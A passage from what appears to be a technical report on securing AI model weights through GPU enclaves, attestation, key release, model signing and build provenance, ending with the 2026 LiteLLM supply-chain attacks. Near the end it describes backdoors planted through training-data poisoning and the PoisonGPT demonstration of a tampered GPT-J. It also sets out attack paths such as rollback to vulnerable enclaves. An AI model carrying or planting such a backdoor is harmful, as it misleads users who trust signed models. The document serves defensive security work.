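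1. The GPU starts, accepts only firmware signed by NVIDIA, and enters confidential mode. A firewall then blocks the host from most of the GPU's control registers and from a protected region that covers most of its memory.
2. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the confidential virtual machine, opens a secure session with the GPU. From one shared secret, the two sides derive 44 keys, with separate keys for different parts of the chip and for each direction of travel.
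3. The virtual machine checks a signed report from the GPU before it sends anything confidential.
4. The virtual machine fetches the encrypted weights from storage and decrypts them in its private memory.
5. NVIDIA's software encrypts the weights again with a session key and puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer, also known as a bounce buffer. This is ordinary shared memory that the GPU can reach and the host can read.
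6. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it, decrypts it, and writes the plain weights into the protected region.
7. The GPU's compute units use the weights there, and the hardware stops them from writing results to unprotected memory. Answers leave through a copy engine, which encrypts them.

The weights are therefore unencrypted in the virtual machine's private memory and in the GPU, but encrypted in transit between them. Gu and colleagues had to infer part of steps 5 and 6 because the software that moves user data is closed-source. But they saw it collecting the right keys, and NVIDIA's white paper describes the same route.

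The firewall hides nearly all of the H100's control registers from the host. When Gu and colleagues scanned them, 99.78 percent of the fields read as zero, but 1,042 still returned values, and NVIDIA hasn't documented what most of those are for. They also found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands but not their headers. A hostile host can therefore follow the driver's activity, and could repeat or skip some commands by changing the queue positions. The duration of large transfers also reveals something about their size. None of this exposed the weights in their tests, and they reported the findings to NVIDIA.

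Confidential mode also switches off tools that would let someone observe a computation, so engineers can't use them to tune a confidential service. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that NVIDIA's profiler could not trace programs on the GPU and that its fine-grained timers gave unusable readings.

The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory and relies on the firewall. Its memory chips are in the same package as the processor, so tapping them would mean opening the package, an attack that NVIDIA's threat model excludes. Chrapek and colleagues say Blackwell encrypts this memory, as do Asad and Grunseid, but Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, say it uses only a firewall. They point out that a long chain of matrix multiplications on a B300 ran at the same speed in both modes. That doesn't settle the question,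 because a fast enough encryption circuit would also leave the speed unchanged, and another of their memory tests ran 9 percent slower.

A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), would remove the staging buffer. Once the virtual machine has checked the GPU, the GPU could read the virtual machine's private memory directly over an encrypted link. The processor, the GPU and any switch between them must support this. Linux gained initial support for the encrypted link in February 2026, but the full path was not yet available on the machines that Asad and Grunseid tested.

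### Several GPUs at once

The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so operators split them across several GPUs joined by NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between its chips. On H100 and H200 systems, a mode called Protected PCIe gives one confidential virtual machine all eight GPUs and the four switches between them. According to NVIDIA, this mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed. Other customers can't read the traffic because they have no access to those switches, but someone who tapped the links could.

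Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. Yin and Wang divided the GPUs of a B300 server among several customers' confidential virtual machines, in groups of one, two, four or eight, all sharing the same switches. Two GPUs in one virtual machine exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second. The software that configures the switches runs on the host, and the signed proof that customers check does not yet cover it. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a next-generation protected domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a single rack.

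Traffic between servers is slower in confidential mode because the network card can't read GPU memory directly, so the data has to pass through the CPU. Chrapek and colleagues cite an earlier measurement of 3 gigabytes per second in confidential mode and 40 without it.

### What confidential mode costs

GPU arithmetic hardly slows down in an enclave. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications at 99.8 percent of normal speed. But published performance losses for whole services range from about 1 percent to nearly 40 percent.

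In the ETH Zurich test, Chrapek and colleagues rented one H100 and served Llama 2 7B with vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 4.4 to 7.5 percent. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) measured larger losses at Anonym, a Mozilla company, in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They report gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 percent for two models, as a share of throughput in confidential mode. As a share of normal throughput, the baseline in the other studies, the losses are 15.0 and 17.5 percent.

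| Study | Hardware | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2 7B on vLLM | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral 7B | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3 30B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3 8B on unmodified SGLang | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5 72B on modified SGLang | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
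| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B), tuned set-up | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B), tuned set-up | About 3% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Several models on vLLM | 13–27% |

The lowest reported slowdowns come from companies with a commercial interest in the technology. NVIDIA reports up to 98 percent of normal inference speed on its Blackwell chips. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, but they also published the 34 to 39 percent losses and traced their causes. Yin and Wang work for Phala, which sells confidential computing too, although their figures are less favorable.

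Most of the slowdown in confidential mode comes from communication between the CPU and GPU. In each step, which produces one token for every user in a batch, the CPU sends the GPU a long series of commands. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per command in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. In a test with vLLM and a 9-billion-parameter model, each step required about 185 commands, so the extra time added up to roughly 2.3 milliseconds. The step lengthened from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, and throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second.

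That test used batches of eight requests. A larger batch needs about the same number of commands per step, but each step involves more arithmetic. If a larger batch stretched the normal step to 15 milliseconds, the same 2.3 milliseconds of overhead would add only about 15 percent. Longer inputs reduce the relative overhead in the same way. Engineers can also record a whole step in advance and launch it with a single command. In a synthetic test, this cut the slowdown caused by confidential computing from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

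The other large loss comes from GPU idle time. Serving programs normally copy finished tokens back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next step, but in confidential mode this copy blocks the program and leaves the GPU idle. With Qwen3 8B on SGLang, another open-source serving program, GPU utilisation fell from 74 to 57 percent at the highest load. Asad and Grunseid moved the copy to a separate thread, which cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as in normal mode. Their best single-GPU result, a loss of under 1 percent, overstates what the software change alone achieves, because it is for a much larger model whose longer steps would make any fixed delay a smaller share of the total anyway.

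Yin and Wang found the same waiting problem on the B300. Turning off the overlapping copies with one setting recovered 57 percent of the lost throughput. A separate copying thread recovered up to 92 percent, but they lost access to the hardware before they could repeat that run. They also found that faster GPUs lose proportionally more throughput, because the arithmetic takes less time but the communication doesn't. The loss was about 10 percent on a slower Blackwell card and 26 percent on the B300, although the software versions differed. Loading a model is also slow, because all the weights have to go through the staging buffer. GPT-OSS-120B took 287 seconds to load with the standard loader and 8.4 seconds with one that Yin and Wang designed for confidential mode.

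Encrypted NVLink adds overhead that larger batches don't reduce, because more requests mean more traffic between the GPUs. On B200s, encryption lowered NVLink bandwidth by 10 to 18 percent. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, the performance loss was 14 percent for answers of 256 tokens and about 1 percent for answers of 2,048, since most of the traffic that slows the service comes from processing the prompt. Using four GPUs halved the typical loss and kept 94 percent of the throughput. In training, where GPUs constantly exchange data, the overhead was 10 to 13 percent.

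Wang and colleagues didn't profile their system, so the cause of their larger loss on the H100 is unconfirmed. Their load test sent Mistral 7B ten requests per second, but the same set-up completed at most about 1.5 per second in another of their tests. The server was probably overloaded throughout, in which case the 22 percent longer wait for the first token was mostly queueing time. They recommend reserving 15 to 25 percent extra capacity at first and then measuring with real traffic. Their larger model also stopped keeping up at a lower load in confidential mode, reaching its maximum throughput at 32 simultaneous requests, compared with about 40 in normal mode.

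## Remote attestation and the release of keys

An enclave protects a model only if the right program is running inside it, and an owner who rents the machine can't look inside to find out. With remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement about what it is running, and someone elsewhere verifies that statement. The owner can then store the encrypted weights almost anywhere and release the decryption key only to a machine that passes this check.

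### Attester, verifier and relying party

The usual vocabulary comes from RFC 9334, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's protocols. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define three main roles:

- The attester is the machine under examination. It produces evidence about itself, such as measurements of its software.
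- The verifier compares the evidence with a policy and issues a result.
- The relying party uses the result to make a decision, such as whether to hand over a key.

The verifier also depends on the chip maker to certify that the key used to sign the evidence belongs to genuine hardware, and on a manufacturer or software publisher to supply the approved measurements.

One of the document's examples is a company that sells devices with a machine-learning model on them and doesn't want anyone, including the buyer, to see the model. The device is the attester, and the company's server is the relying party. After a successful check, the server sends either the model or a key that decrypts a copy already on the device.

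Evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the "background-check" model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. In the "passport" model, the attester sends its evidence directly to the verifier and receives a signed result that it can present to multiple relying parties. This avoids repeated checks, but the result can become outdated, so each relying party must limit how old a result it will accept. One service can be both verifier and relying party, as a key management service (KMS) often is.

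### The exchange, step by step

On AMD's SEV-SNP the exchange works as follows, according to Asad and colleagues:

1. While the host loads the virtual machine, AMD's Secure Processor computes a launch measurement. It chains the hashes of the initial memory pages, much as a TPM register does, and includes each page's address.
2. The verifier sends the running virtual machine a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
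3. The virtual machine asks the Secure Processor for a report and supplies 64 bytes of its own choosing, such as the nonce or a hash of the nonce and other data.
4. The Secure Processor writes the measurement, the 64 bytes, its firmware versions and various settings into a report of about a kilobyte, and signs it with the chip's versioned key.
5. The verifier fetches the chip's certificate from AMD and follows the chain upwards. AMD's root key signs a key for each processor family, and the family key signs a certificate for each chip and firmware version. The verifier also consults AMD's list of revoked certificates.
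6. The verifier checks the signature on the report and compares the contents with its policy.

The verifier should keep its own copy of AMD's root key. If it downloaded the root each time, someone who controlled the network could substitute a false one and sign everything beneath it.

A valid signature proves only that genuine AMD hardware produced the report. Attackers can rent genuine AMD hardware too, so most of the security comes from the comparison in the last step. The measurement has to match an approved value, debug mode has to be off, the firmware has to meet a minimum version, and the 64 bytes have to contain what the verifier expects. The model owner calculates the approved measurement in advance from the same firmware, operating system kernel and start-up options. A single different byte, such as a timestamp that a build tool inserts, changes the measurement, so the owner has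 to be able to rebuild the software exactly.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes how Intel TDX achieves the same result differently. A small SGX enclave written by Intel signs the report, another Intel enclave certifies the signing key, and Intel issues a certificate for the platform. Unlike SEV-SNP, TDX also has four registers that software can extend after start-up, so its reports can cover programs that load later. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* page, the signature comes from either a hardware module or a virtual TPM implemented in software, depending on the technology. A model owner who accepts the software signature has to trust whoever runs that software.

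The nonce proves that the hardware signed the report after the verifier chose the number. A signed timestamp would be simpler, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that many enclaves have no clock of their own, and the operator controls the clock outside. The nonce doesn't show when the hardware took the measurements, which may have been when the machine started, months before the hardware signed them.

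### How a report unlocks a model

The host loads the program into an enclave and can normally read it beforehand, so the owner can't hide a decryption key in it. The key has to arrive after the enclave has started and proved what it is.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design that uses envelope encryption. The owner encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key, the wrapping key, which stays inside the key management service (KMS). The encrypted data key can be stored next to the encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage. Because the KMS handles only the data key, it never has to process terabytes of weights, and the owner can replace the wrapping key by re-encrypting a few dozen bytes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against using one data key for too many copies or models, because a leaked key exposes everything it protects and model weights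 can be too large for a cipher to encrypt safely under one key.

When a server needs the model, the release goes like this:

1. The host copies the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key into the enclave.
2. The enclave generates a temporary key pair and opens an encrypted connection to the KMS through the host's network.
3. The enclave obtains a signed report that contains the temporary public key, and sends it to the KMS with the wrapped data key.
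4. The KMS checks the report, unwraps the data key, encrypts it to the temporary public key and sends it back.
5. The enclave decrypts the data key with its temporary private key, then decrypts the weights in its own memory.

Amazon's cloud supports attestation-based key release for Nitro Enclaves. When a request includes a signed report, the response leaves the usual field for decrypted data empty and instead contains a copy encrypted to the enclave's public key. AWS doesn't let customers sign reports with their own certificates. A request without a report still gets the plain data key if the key's policy allows it, so customers have to write a policy that refuses such requests, using the conditions on report contents that AWS provides.

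Each check blocks a different attack by someone who controls the host.

| What is missing | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Comparison of the measurement | Run a program of their own in a genuine enclave and receive the data key |
| Check that debug mode is off | Run the approved program in debug mode and read its memory |
| Signature and certificate chain | Write a false report with no enclave at all |
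| Minimum firmware version | Run the approved program on firmware with a known flaw |
| Public key inside the signed report | Attach their own public key to a genuine report and receive the data key |
| Encryption of the data key to that public key | Read the data key if they can break or intercept the connection to the KMS |
| Fresh nonce | Reuse an old report |

An attacker gains little by reusing an old attestation report, because the KMS would encrypt the data key to a temporary key that only the original enclave held. The old report becomes useful if the attacker later extracts that temporary key, for instance through a newly discovered flaw, because the report would still look valid. If the KMS requires a nonce, the attacker needs a new report, which shows the current firmware version.

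Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a design in which both the model owner and the user check the enclave, the owner before releasing the key to the weights and the user before sending any data. The user also needs to know that the connection ends inside the enclave. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that a report establishes the properties of an environment, but something else has to tie those properties to the endpoint that receives the data. The usual method is to put a hash of the server's public key into the report. Without this link, the host could pass along a genuine report from an enclave, end the connection itself and read the prompt. *PRA-TLS* (2026) addresses the related relay attack, in which valid evidence from one machine passes as evidence about another.

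Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a small program, called a loader, that decrypts the model weights and passes them to the accelerator. The rest of the inference software, which is large and changes often, never handles the unencrypted weights. A TPM measures the loader's start-up, and a key server releases keys only if the measurement is correct. Because not every accelerator fully supports confidential computing, Anthropic said it would rely on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the data centre. Attestation therefore shows which loader is running, but the loader's isolation depends partly on trusting the providers. Anthropic called this early research and did not commit to a product.

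### Where the KMS can sit

Whoever controls the KMS decides which machines can read the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for it.

| Location | Main advantage | What the model owner has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own KMS | Often has built-in support for checking reports | The provider, and everyone who can change the key's policy |
| A machine the model owner runs | The provider can't change the policy | The owner's own engineering, and a connection over an outside network |
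| Inside the inference enclave | The wrapping key never leaves the enclave | The enclave's hardware and code, including a KMS the owner has to build |

The cloud provider's KMS is the easiest to use, but it weakens the enclave's protection against the provider. The enclave stops the provider from reading weights in memory, but the provider still runs the service that can decrypt the stored copy. An intruder in the owner's cloud account could also grant themselves access by editing the key's policy. A company that worries mostly about outsiders and other tenants may reasonably accept this arrangement, but one that wants protection from the provider can't.

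A KMS on the owner's machine removes the provider from the decision to release keys. The owner then has to protect the keys and write code that validates attestation reports correctly, both of which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider hard. An error in signature checking would let an attacker substitute a malicious enclave, so a home-made KMS could easily be less secure than the provider's.

Placing the KMS inside the enclave gives the strongest protection in theory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as effectively demanding it, because the key to the weights must exist only inside an enclave. However, some enclaves that cover a virtual machine have no persistent storage and no reproducible source of secret random numbers, so a restart would erase the key. One workaround is an enclave that never shuts down and keeps the key in its encrypted memory, but this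 adds complications. Attestation is still necessary, since whoever encrypts the weights for the enclave must first check that it is the right one.

Anthropic also raised the possibility of other parties running key servers and checking the code themselves. Users would then not depend solely on Anthropic's judgement about which software may read their prompts.

Wherever the KMS is located, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every decryption of the weights. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the KMS offline except when a server has to load the model.

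### Tying the GPU to the virtual machine

A confidential GPU produces its own report, separate from the processor's. For NVIDIA's chips, Gu and colleagues describe a chain of five certificates from the key that signs the report up to NVIDIA's root. The GPU derives that key from a secret fused into the chip, combined with measurements of its firmware. The verifier compares the report with approved values, and the user should switch the GPU to its ready state only after this check succeeds.

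Two genuine reports don't prove that the two devices belong together. A hostile operator could present a report from a confidential GPU in one place while the virtual machine sends its weights to an unprotected GPU in another. Researchers have already exploited this gap. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, NVIDIA's reports were not tied to a particular virtual machine, so the attackers could borrow a valid one. (Their attack also involved forging the processor's report.)

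Intel (2026) warns that a GPU alone is not a complete enclave and recommends checking the processor and GPU in one request. Its verification service checks the processor's evidence, sends the evidence for up to eight GPUs to NVIDIA's service, and returns one signed result. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel's service issues no result, and the nonce can expire during a long delay.

Checking the processor's and GPU's reports in one request establishes that both are genuine, but binding them together requires a cryptographic link. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system in which software in the virtual machine collects the GPU's report and places it in the data field of the processor's report, so that the processor's signature covers both. The link is only as trustworthy as the software that collected the GPU's report,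 which is another reason to measure that software.

Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are drafting a common format for such combined results. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, state that the relying party should release secrets only if the processor, the virtual machine and every GPU are bound together and trusted. A field in the result records whether the verifier could prove the binding, as "true", "false" or "unknown". The field is optional, so a relying party has to check that it is present and set to "true".

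The May 2026 version of the draft also assumes that the set of GPUs never changes after the check and that GPUs don't share confidential data directly over links such as NVLink. The second assumption excludes any model too large for one GPU.

### Withdrawing approval

A KMS policy usually contains a list of approved measurements. Suppose version 12 of an inference enclave has a flaw that lets a malicious input take control of it. The owner fixes the flaw in version 13 and moves every server to it, but leaves version 12 on the list. An attacker who controls a host can start the old version, which still produces a genuine report with an approved measurement. The KMS sends it the data key, and the attacker uses the flaw to extract the weights. This attack, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave", is the enclave version of a firmware rollback.

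The owner has to remove an enclave's approval when retiring it, and immediately if the reason is a security flaw. SEV-SNP also supports approving every program signed with a particular key. The owner then doesn't have to keep a list of measurements, but can more easily leave an old version approved by mistake, because it is signed with the same key as the new one. The attestation report includes a security version number for the virtual machine, and a careful verifier would set a minimum for it.

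Gloria Z (2026) argues in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that a deployment on old firmware should count as insecure as soon as a patch exists. But in 2022, according to a timeline published by Unmitigated Risk, vulnerable SGX machines kept their "trusted" status for months after researchers disclosed the flaws. The drawback of withdrawing trust quickly is that every server that hasn't yet updated loses access to the model.

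### Release as a lease

Removing an approval stops future key releases but does not affect servers that already have the key. If the owner removes version 12 from the approved list on Monday, a server that loaded the weights on Sunday can keep running them until someone restarts it.

Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* therefore treats release as a renewable lease, which ends when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. With a 24-hour lease, the server would have to send a new report by Monday evening. The KMS would reject that report, and the enclave would erase the key and the weights. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware*, servers must similarly pass attestation to unlock their disks at start-up, and outside validators keep collecting new reports while the machines run.

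When a lease expires, the program inside the enclave has to erase the weights, so an attacker who has taken over that program can keep them. In that case the owner should treat the weights as stolen. Expiry is more effective for things an outside party controls, such as access to a database or the next batch of customer data. The enclave also needs a clock that the operator can't turn back, or regular contact with a server that has one.

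With short leases, a running model depends on the KMS and the verification services, so an outage at any of them could stop it. Short leases also conflict with the advice to keep the KMS offline, because an offline KMS can't renew leases. An owner has to choose between limiting how long a compromised server keeps its access and limiting how often the key is exposed to the network. Disconnected edge devices can't use live withdrawal, and Microsoft recommends that they check and enforce their rules locally.

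### What a valid report proves

If every check succeeds, an SEV-SNP report establishes four facts, according to Asad and colleagues:

- Genuine AMD hardware running SEV-SNP produced it.
- The hardware had particular firmware and microcode versions.
- The virtual machine started from a particular set of bytes.
- The virtual machine supplied particular data, such as a public key or nonce, when it asked for the report.

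All four depend on AMD's keys remaining secret, and researchers have already extracted the secret behind those keys from an EPYC Milan processor.

A measurement identifies a program but does not show whether the program is safe. A program with a serious bug has a valid measurement, and so does one that sends a copy of every prompt to its developer. To find out whether a program is safe, someone has to read its source code and confirm that the measured program was built from it.

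The measurement may also leave out something important. SEV-SNP's launch measurement doesn't cover files that the virtual machine reads from disk after it starts, or code it downloads. Gloria Z notes that the security firm Trail of Bits found incomplete measurement was a major source of vulnerabilities in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI design. Settings such as environment variables can change what a program does without changing its measurement. One remedy, which Gloria Z describes in the design of the company Tinfoil, is to measure a configuration file and a small boot program that enforces it before anything else runs.

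An attestation report describes the machine at start-up, so it can't show what happened afterwards. If an attacker breaks into the virtual machine an hour after launch, the launch measurement stays the same and the machine still produces valid reports. A break-in before the report is worse, because the attacker could make the virtual machine put the attacker's own public key in the report. Repeated attestation, and therefore a lease, catches outdated firmware and withdrawn versions, but it doesn't catch this kind of intrusion unless the system also measures what runs later.

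An attestation report also does not prove where the machine is. Rezabek and colleagues consider an operator who claims to use a reputable cloud but runs the enclave on hardware in a private building. The report would be genuine, yet the operator could open the server and attack the memory connections, which researchers have done with equipment costing under $1,000. Chip makers' security models exclude such attacks, so the customer is relying on physical security that the report does not verify.

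To show where an enclave is running, Rezabek and colleagues combine the processor's report with one from a TPM whose certificate comes from the cloud provider. If the two sets of measurements match, the customer has evidence that the enclave is running on that provider's hardware. They built this for Intel TDX on Google Cloud. It wouldn't yet work with SEV-SNP, which lacks the necessary runtime registers. They also assume that the provider won't tamper with its own machines, because it would lose more if discovered than it could gain. That is a reasonable assumption for a customer worried about a small hosting company, but it doesn't help a model owner whose main concern is the cloud provider itself.

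## Provenance of code and model files

Attestation shows which program a server is running, but it often leaves out files that the program loads later, which usually include a model's weights. Owners therefore also need provenance, which is evidence of where a file came from and how its makers built it.

In September 2026 Microsoft put the difference as two questions for anyone about to release weights, keys or data to a machine:

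- Do I trust this machine and the software that will run the model?
- Do I trust the files it will load, because I trust the system that built and delivered them?

Provenance deals with the files, whereas attestation deals with the machine. Besides the weights, Microsoft lists descriptions of the tools a model can use, agent definitions and the indexes a model searches for documents among these files, because a change to any of them can change what the model does.

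### A good machine with a bad file, and the reverse

Suppose a hospital runs a diagnostic model in an enclave. The firmware is up to date, the program is the approved one, and the attestation report passes every check. But someone has altered the weights so that the model misreads one kind of scan. The report looks the same because the weights are an input to the program, and the program itself has not changed.

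Encrypting the weights solves part of this problem. Common ciphers such as AES-GCM detect changes as well as hide the data, so an attacker who can reach only the storage can't substitute a different file. But if an attacker altered the weights before the owner encrypted them, the key service will still release the key and the enclave will decrypt the poisoned model without an error.

If a server has no enclave, an intruder who controls its hypervisor can copy a model's weights from memory, or change them after the file's hash and signature have been correctly verified. The software that checks the signature runs on the same compromised machine, so the intruder can also make it accept any file.

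The two kinds of evidence work best together. The enclave program can contain the model developer's public key and reject any model without a valid signature. The program's measurement then covers the key and the checking code, so a remote party who approves the measurement knows that the program checks signatures. On Intel TDX, the program can also record the model's hash in an extendable register, which puts the model's identity in the attestation report.

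### How a developer signs a model

A large model consists of many files, including pieces of the weights, a configuration file and the table that splits text into tokens. Signing usually works like this:

1. The developer's software computes a hash of every file and writes the hashes into a list, called a manifest.
2. It signs the manifest with the developer's private key.
3. It publishes the signature and adds a record of it to a public log.
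4. The user's software hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature and the log record. It refuses to load the model if anything differs.

The manifest should cover every file that affects behaviour, including adapters, which are small files that adjust a finished model for a particular task (SC Media, *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown*). A signed model with an unsigned adapter gives the user little more assurance than an unsigned model.

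A signature check is reliable only if the user has the correct public key. LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets programs use many companies' AI models through one interface, and its developers sign its container images. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) advises users to fetch the public key by the hash of the exact source-code version that introduced it. Fetching the key by a release label is easier, but someone who can point the label to a different version can also substitute a key.

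A public log is a list of signatures that anyone can read and nobody can secretly rewrite. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. Changing an old entry would change the final hash, which outsiders have already saved. Proving that an entry is in a log of a million entries takes only about 20 hashes. A thief can still sign with a stolen key, but the developer can spot the unexpected entry if users reject signatures missing from the log and the developer monitors it.

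Some developers have stopped keeping a long-lived signing key. In "keyless" signing, the software creates a temporary key, and a certificate authority ties it to an identity, such as a particular build process, for a few minutes. A log records that the signature was made during those minutes. LiteLLM switched to this method in November 2026.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, warns that developers release most models without a cryptographic signature, according to SC Media.

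### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows who signed a model file, but not how the model behaves. An attacker who poisons the training data can give a model a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. The developer then tests the model, finds nothing wrong and signs it in good faith, and every later check passes. Inspecting the weights doesn't help much because the backdoor is spread across billions of them, and tests cover only the inputs that testers think to try.

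Researchers at Mithril Security showed how easily a tampered model can escape notice. They altered GPT-J, an openly available language model, to give false historical claims in reply to certain prompts, and uploaded it to Hugging Face as PoisonGPT. It passed benchmarks and otherwise behaved normally. Because they made the change after GPT-J's release, users could have detected it by checking the original developer's signature, if there had been one. A signature would not have revealed the same change if it had been made before signing.

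Tracing a training backdoor to its source also requires records of the training data. Guo and Tomlinson say operators need a chain of custody for data from its arrival to its influence on the weights, and they expect this to be difficult at the speed of AI training. Developers also build on other people's models and datasets, because training is expensive and good data is scarce, so other people hold part of the history. The records are mainly useful for working out which models were trained on a dataset that turns out to be poisoned. Even complete records wouldn't prove that the data was harmless.

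A model file's format also affects whether it can run code. Some older model files use Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that run as soon as a program loads the file. The safetensors format holds only the model's numbers and a description of their layout, so the file can't carry a program, whoever signed it.

### Who vouches for the enclave's program

An enclave program for AI inference decrypts the weights and the users' prompts, so the model owner, the users and the infrastructure operator need to know that it won't leak them. Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show whether it is safe.

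Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend opening the program's source code to all parties. The model owner and the operator can own the code jointly, or publish it so that users can inspect it too. The model owner loses little by opening the code, because the program doesn't have to contain any secrets. The program can also be a general loader that works for many models, so a new model doesn't necessarily need a new audit.

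But the enclave runs a compiled program, and whoever compiled it could have added something. If the model owner compiled it, users can't rule out a hidden function that copies their prompts. If the operator did, the model owner has the same worry about the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three ways to address this problem.

With **reproducible builds**, one party builds and publishes the program, and others rebuild it from the same source and check that they get an identical file. They can also compute the expected measurement and compare it with the one in the attestation report. Every step must give the same result each time, including compiling the code, packaging it in a container and turning the container into an enclave image. Setting this up takes engineering work, but afterwards anyone can repeat the check without special skill. The check won't detect tampering if all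 the parties use the same tampered compiler, since they will all get the same tampered program.

In binary comparison, analysts use tools such as BinDiff to look for differences between the published program and its source. This works without a reproducible build, but for every release the analysts have to judge whether each difference is a harmless effect of the compiler or something planted. They could easily miss a small deliberate flaw.

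**An independently built program.** A third party or an open-source project builds the program and publishes evidence that it matches the code. This takes the least work for everyone else, but they have to trust the builder. The evidence usually comes from one of the other two methods, so the parties should check that it exists and that they could reproduce it.

Reproducible builds are the best choice where engineers can achieve them, because each party can check the build on its own computer instead of trusting someone else. They don't detect flaws in the source code or in the libraries and language interpreter in the image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty image and adding only what the program needs.

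### Why attackers go after the build system

A build system is the set of servers and scripts that turns source code into a finished program, tests it and publishes it. It usually holds the credentials for publishing, so an attacker who controls it can release a malicious program that looks official, and users will install it through ordinary updates. Reviewing the source code does not reveal the attack, because the malicious code is added during the build.

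An attacker who can tamper with the build of a confidential AI service can read the model weights without breaking the enclave. The attacker adds code to the enclave program during the build, and once the owner approves the new measurement, the key service sends the key to the altered program.

Attackers can also target the tools that the build system uses. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention a 2016 conference talk which showed that developers were downloading build tools for Intel SGX enclaves over an unencrypted connection, so someone on the network could have replaced the tools.

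Microsoft's approach treats the build system as another machine whose state must be verified. The verifier examines evidence about the machine that built the file, then about whatever produced that machine's software, and so on until it reaches hardware it accepts. This gives a stronger guarantee than a signature alone, which doesn't show whether the machine that made the file was in an approved state.

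### Two attacks on LiteLLM

Attackers have targeted the AI software supply chain since at least 2022. Guo and Tomlinson cite a malicious dependency called torchtriton, which hit the machine-learning framework PyTorch in December 2022, and the criminal group NullBulge, which poisoned code repositories on Hugging Face and GitHub in 2024. Attackers hit LiteLLM twice in 2026, and the second attack succeeded even though LiteLLM's makers had tightened their release process after the first. LiteLLM had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, and it often runs on systems that also hold the keys for several AI services.

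The March attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system used to look for vulnerable software and that a criminal group called TeamPCP had compromised. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) explains that Trivy's maker, Aqua, had replaced its credentials after an earlier break-in but didn't revoke all the old ones at once. The attackers may have used a token that still worked to steal the new ones. LiteLLM's build system didn't pin Trivy to a specific version. According to Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), every build step also shared one environment that contained the publishing credentials, so the compromised scanner could read them.

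On 24 March the attackers bypassed the build system and uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the public index from which Python users install packages. The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and keys. In one version, it ran whenever Python started, even if the user never opened LiteLLM. PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes. In August the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

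LiteLLM responded by signing its container images, separating its build stages and limiting who could publish. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that only one account, tied to a specific office laptop, could release new versions, although the team had temporarily widened release rights just before the October attack.

That attack began in May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. The company removed the file but never revoked the key. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the attacker used it in October to obtain a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories. The attacker then made the official release process fetch its source from Berri-AI/litellm, a repository whose name differs from the real BerriAI/litellm only by a hyphen. LiteLLM's own pipeline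 "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0 on 21 October.

It stayed on PyPI for less than two hours, and Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, counted about 49,000 downloads. Within hours the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the credentials could access. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

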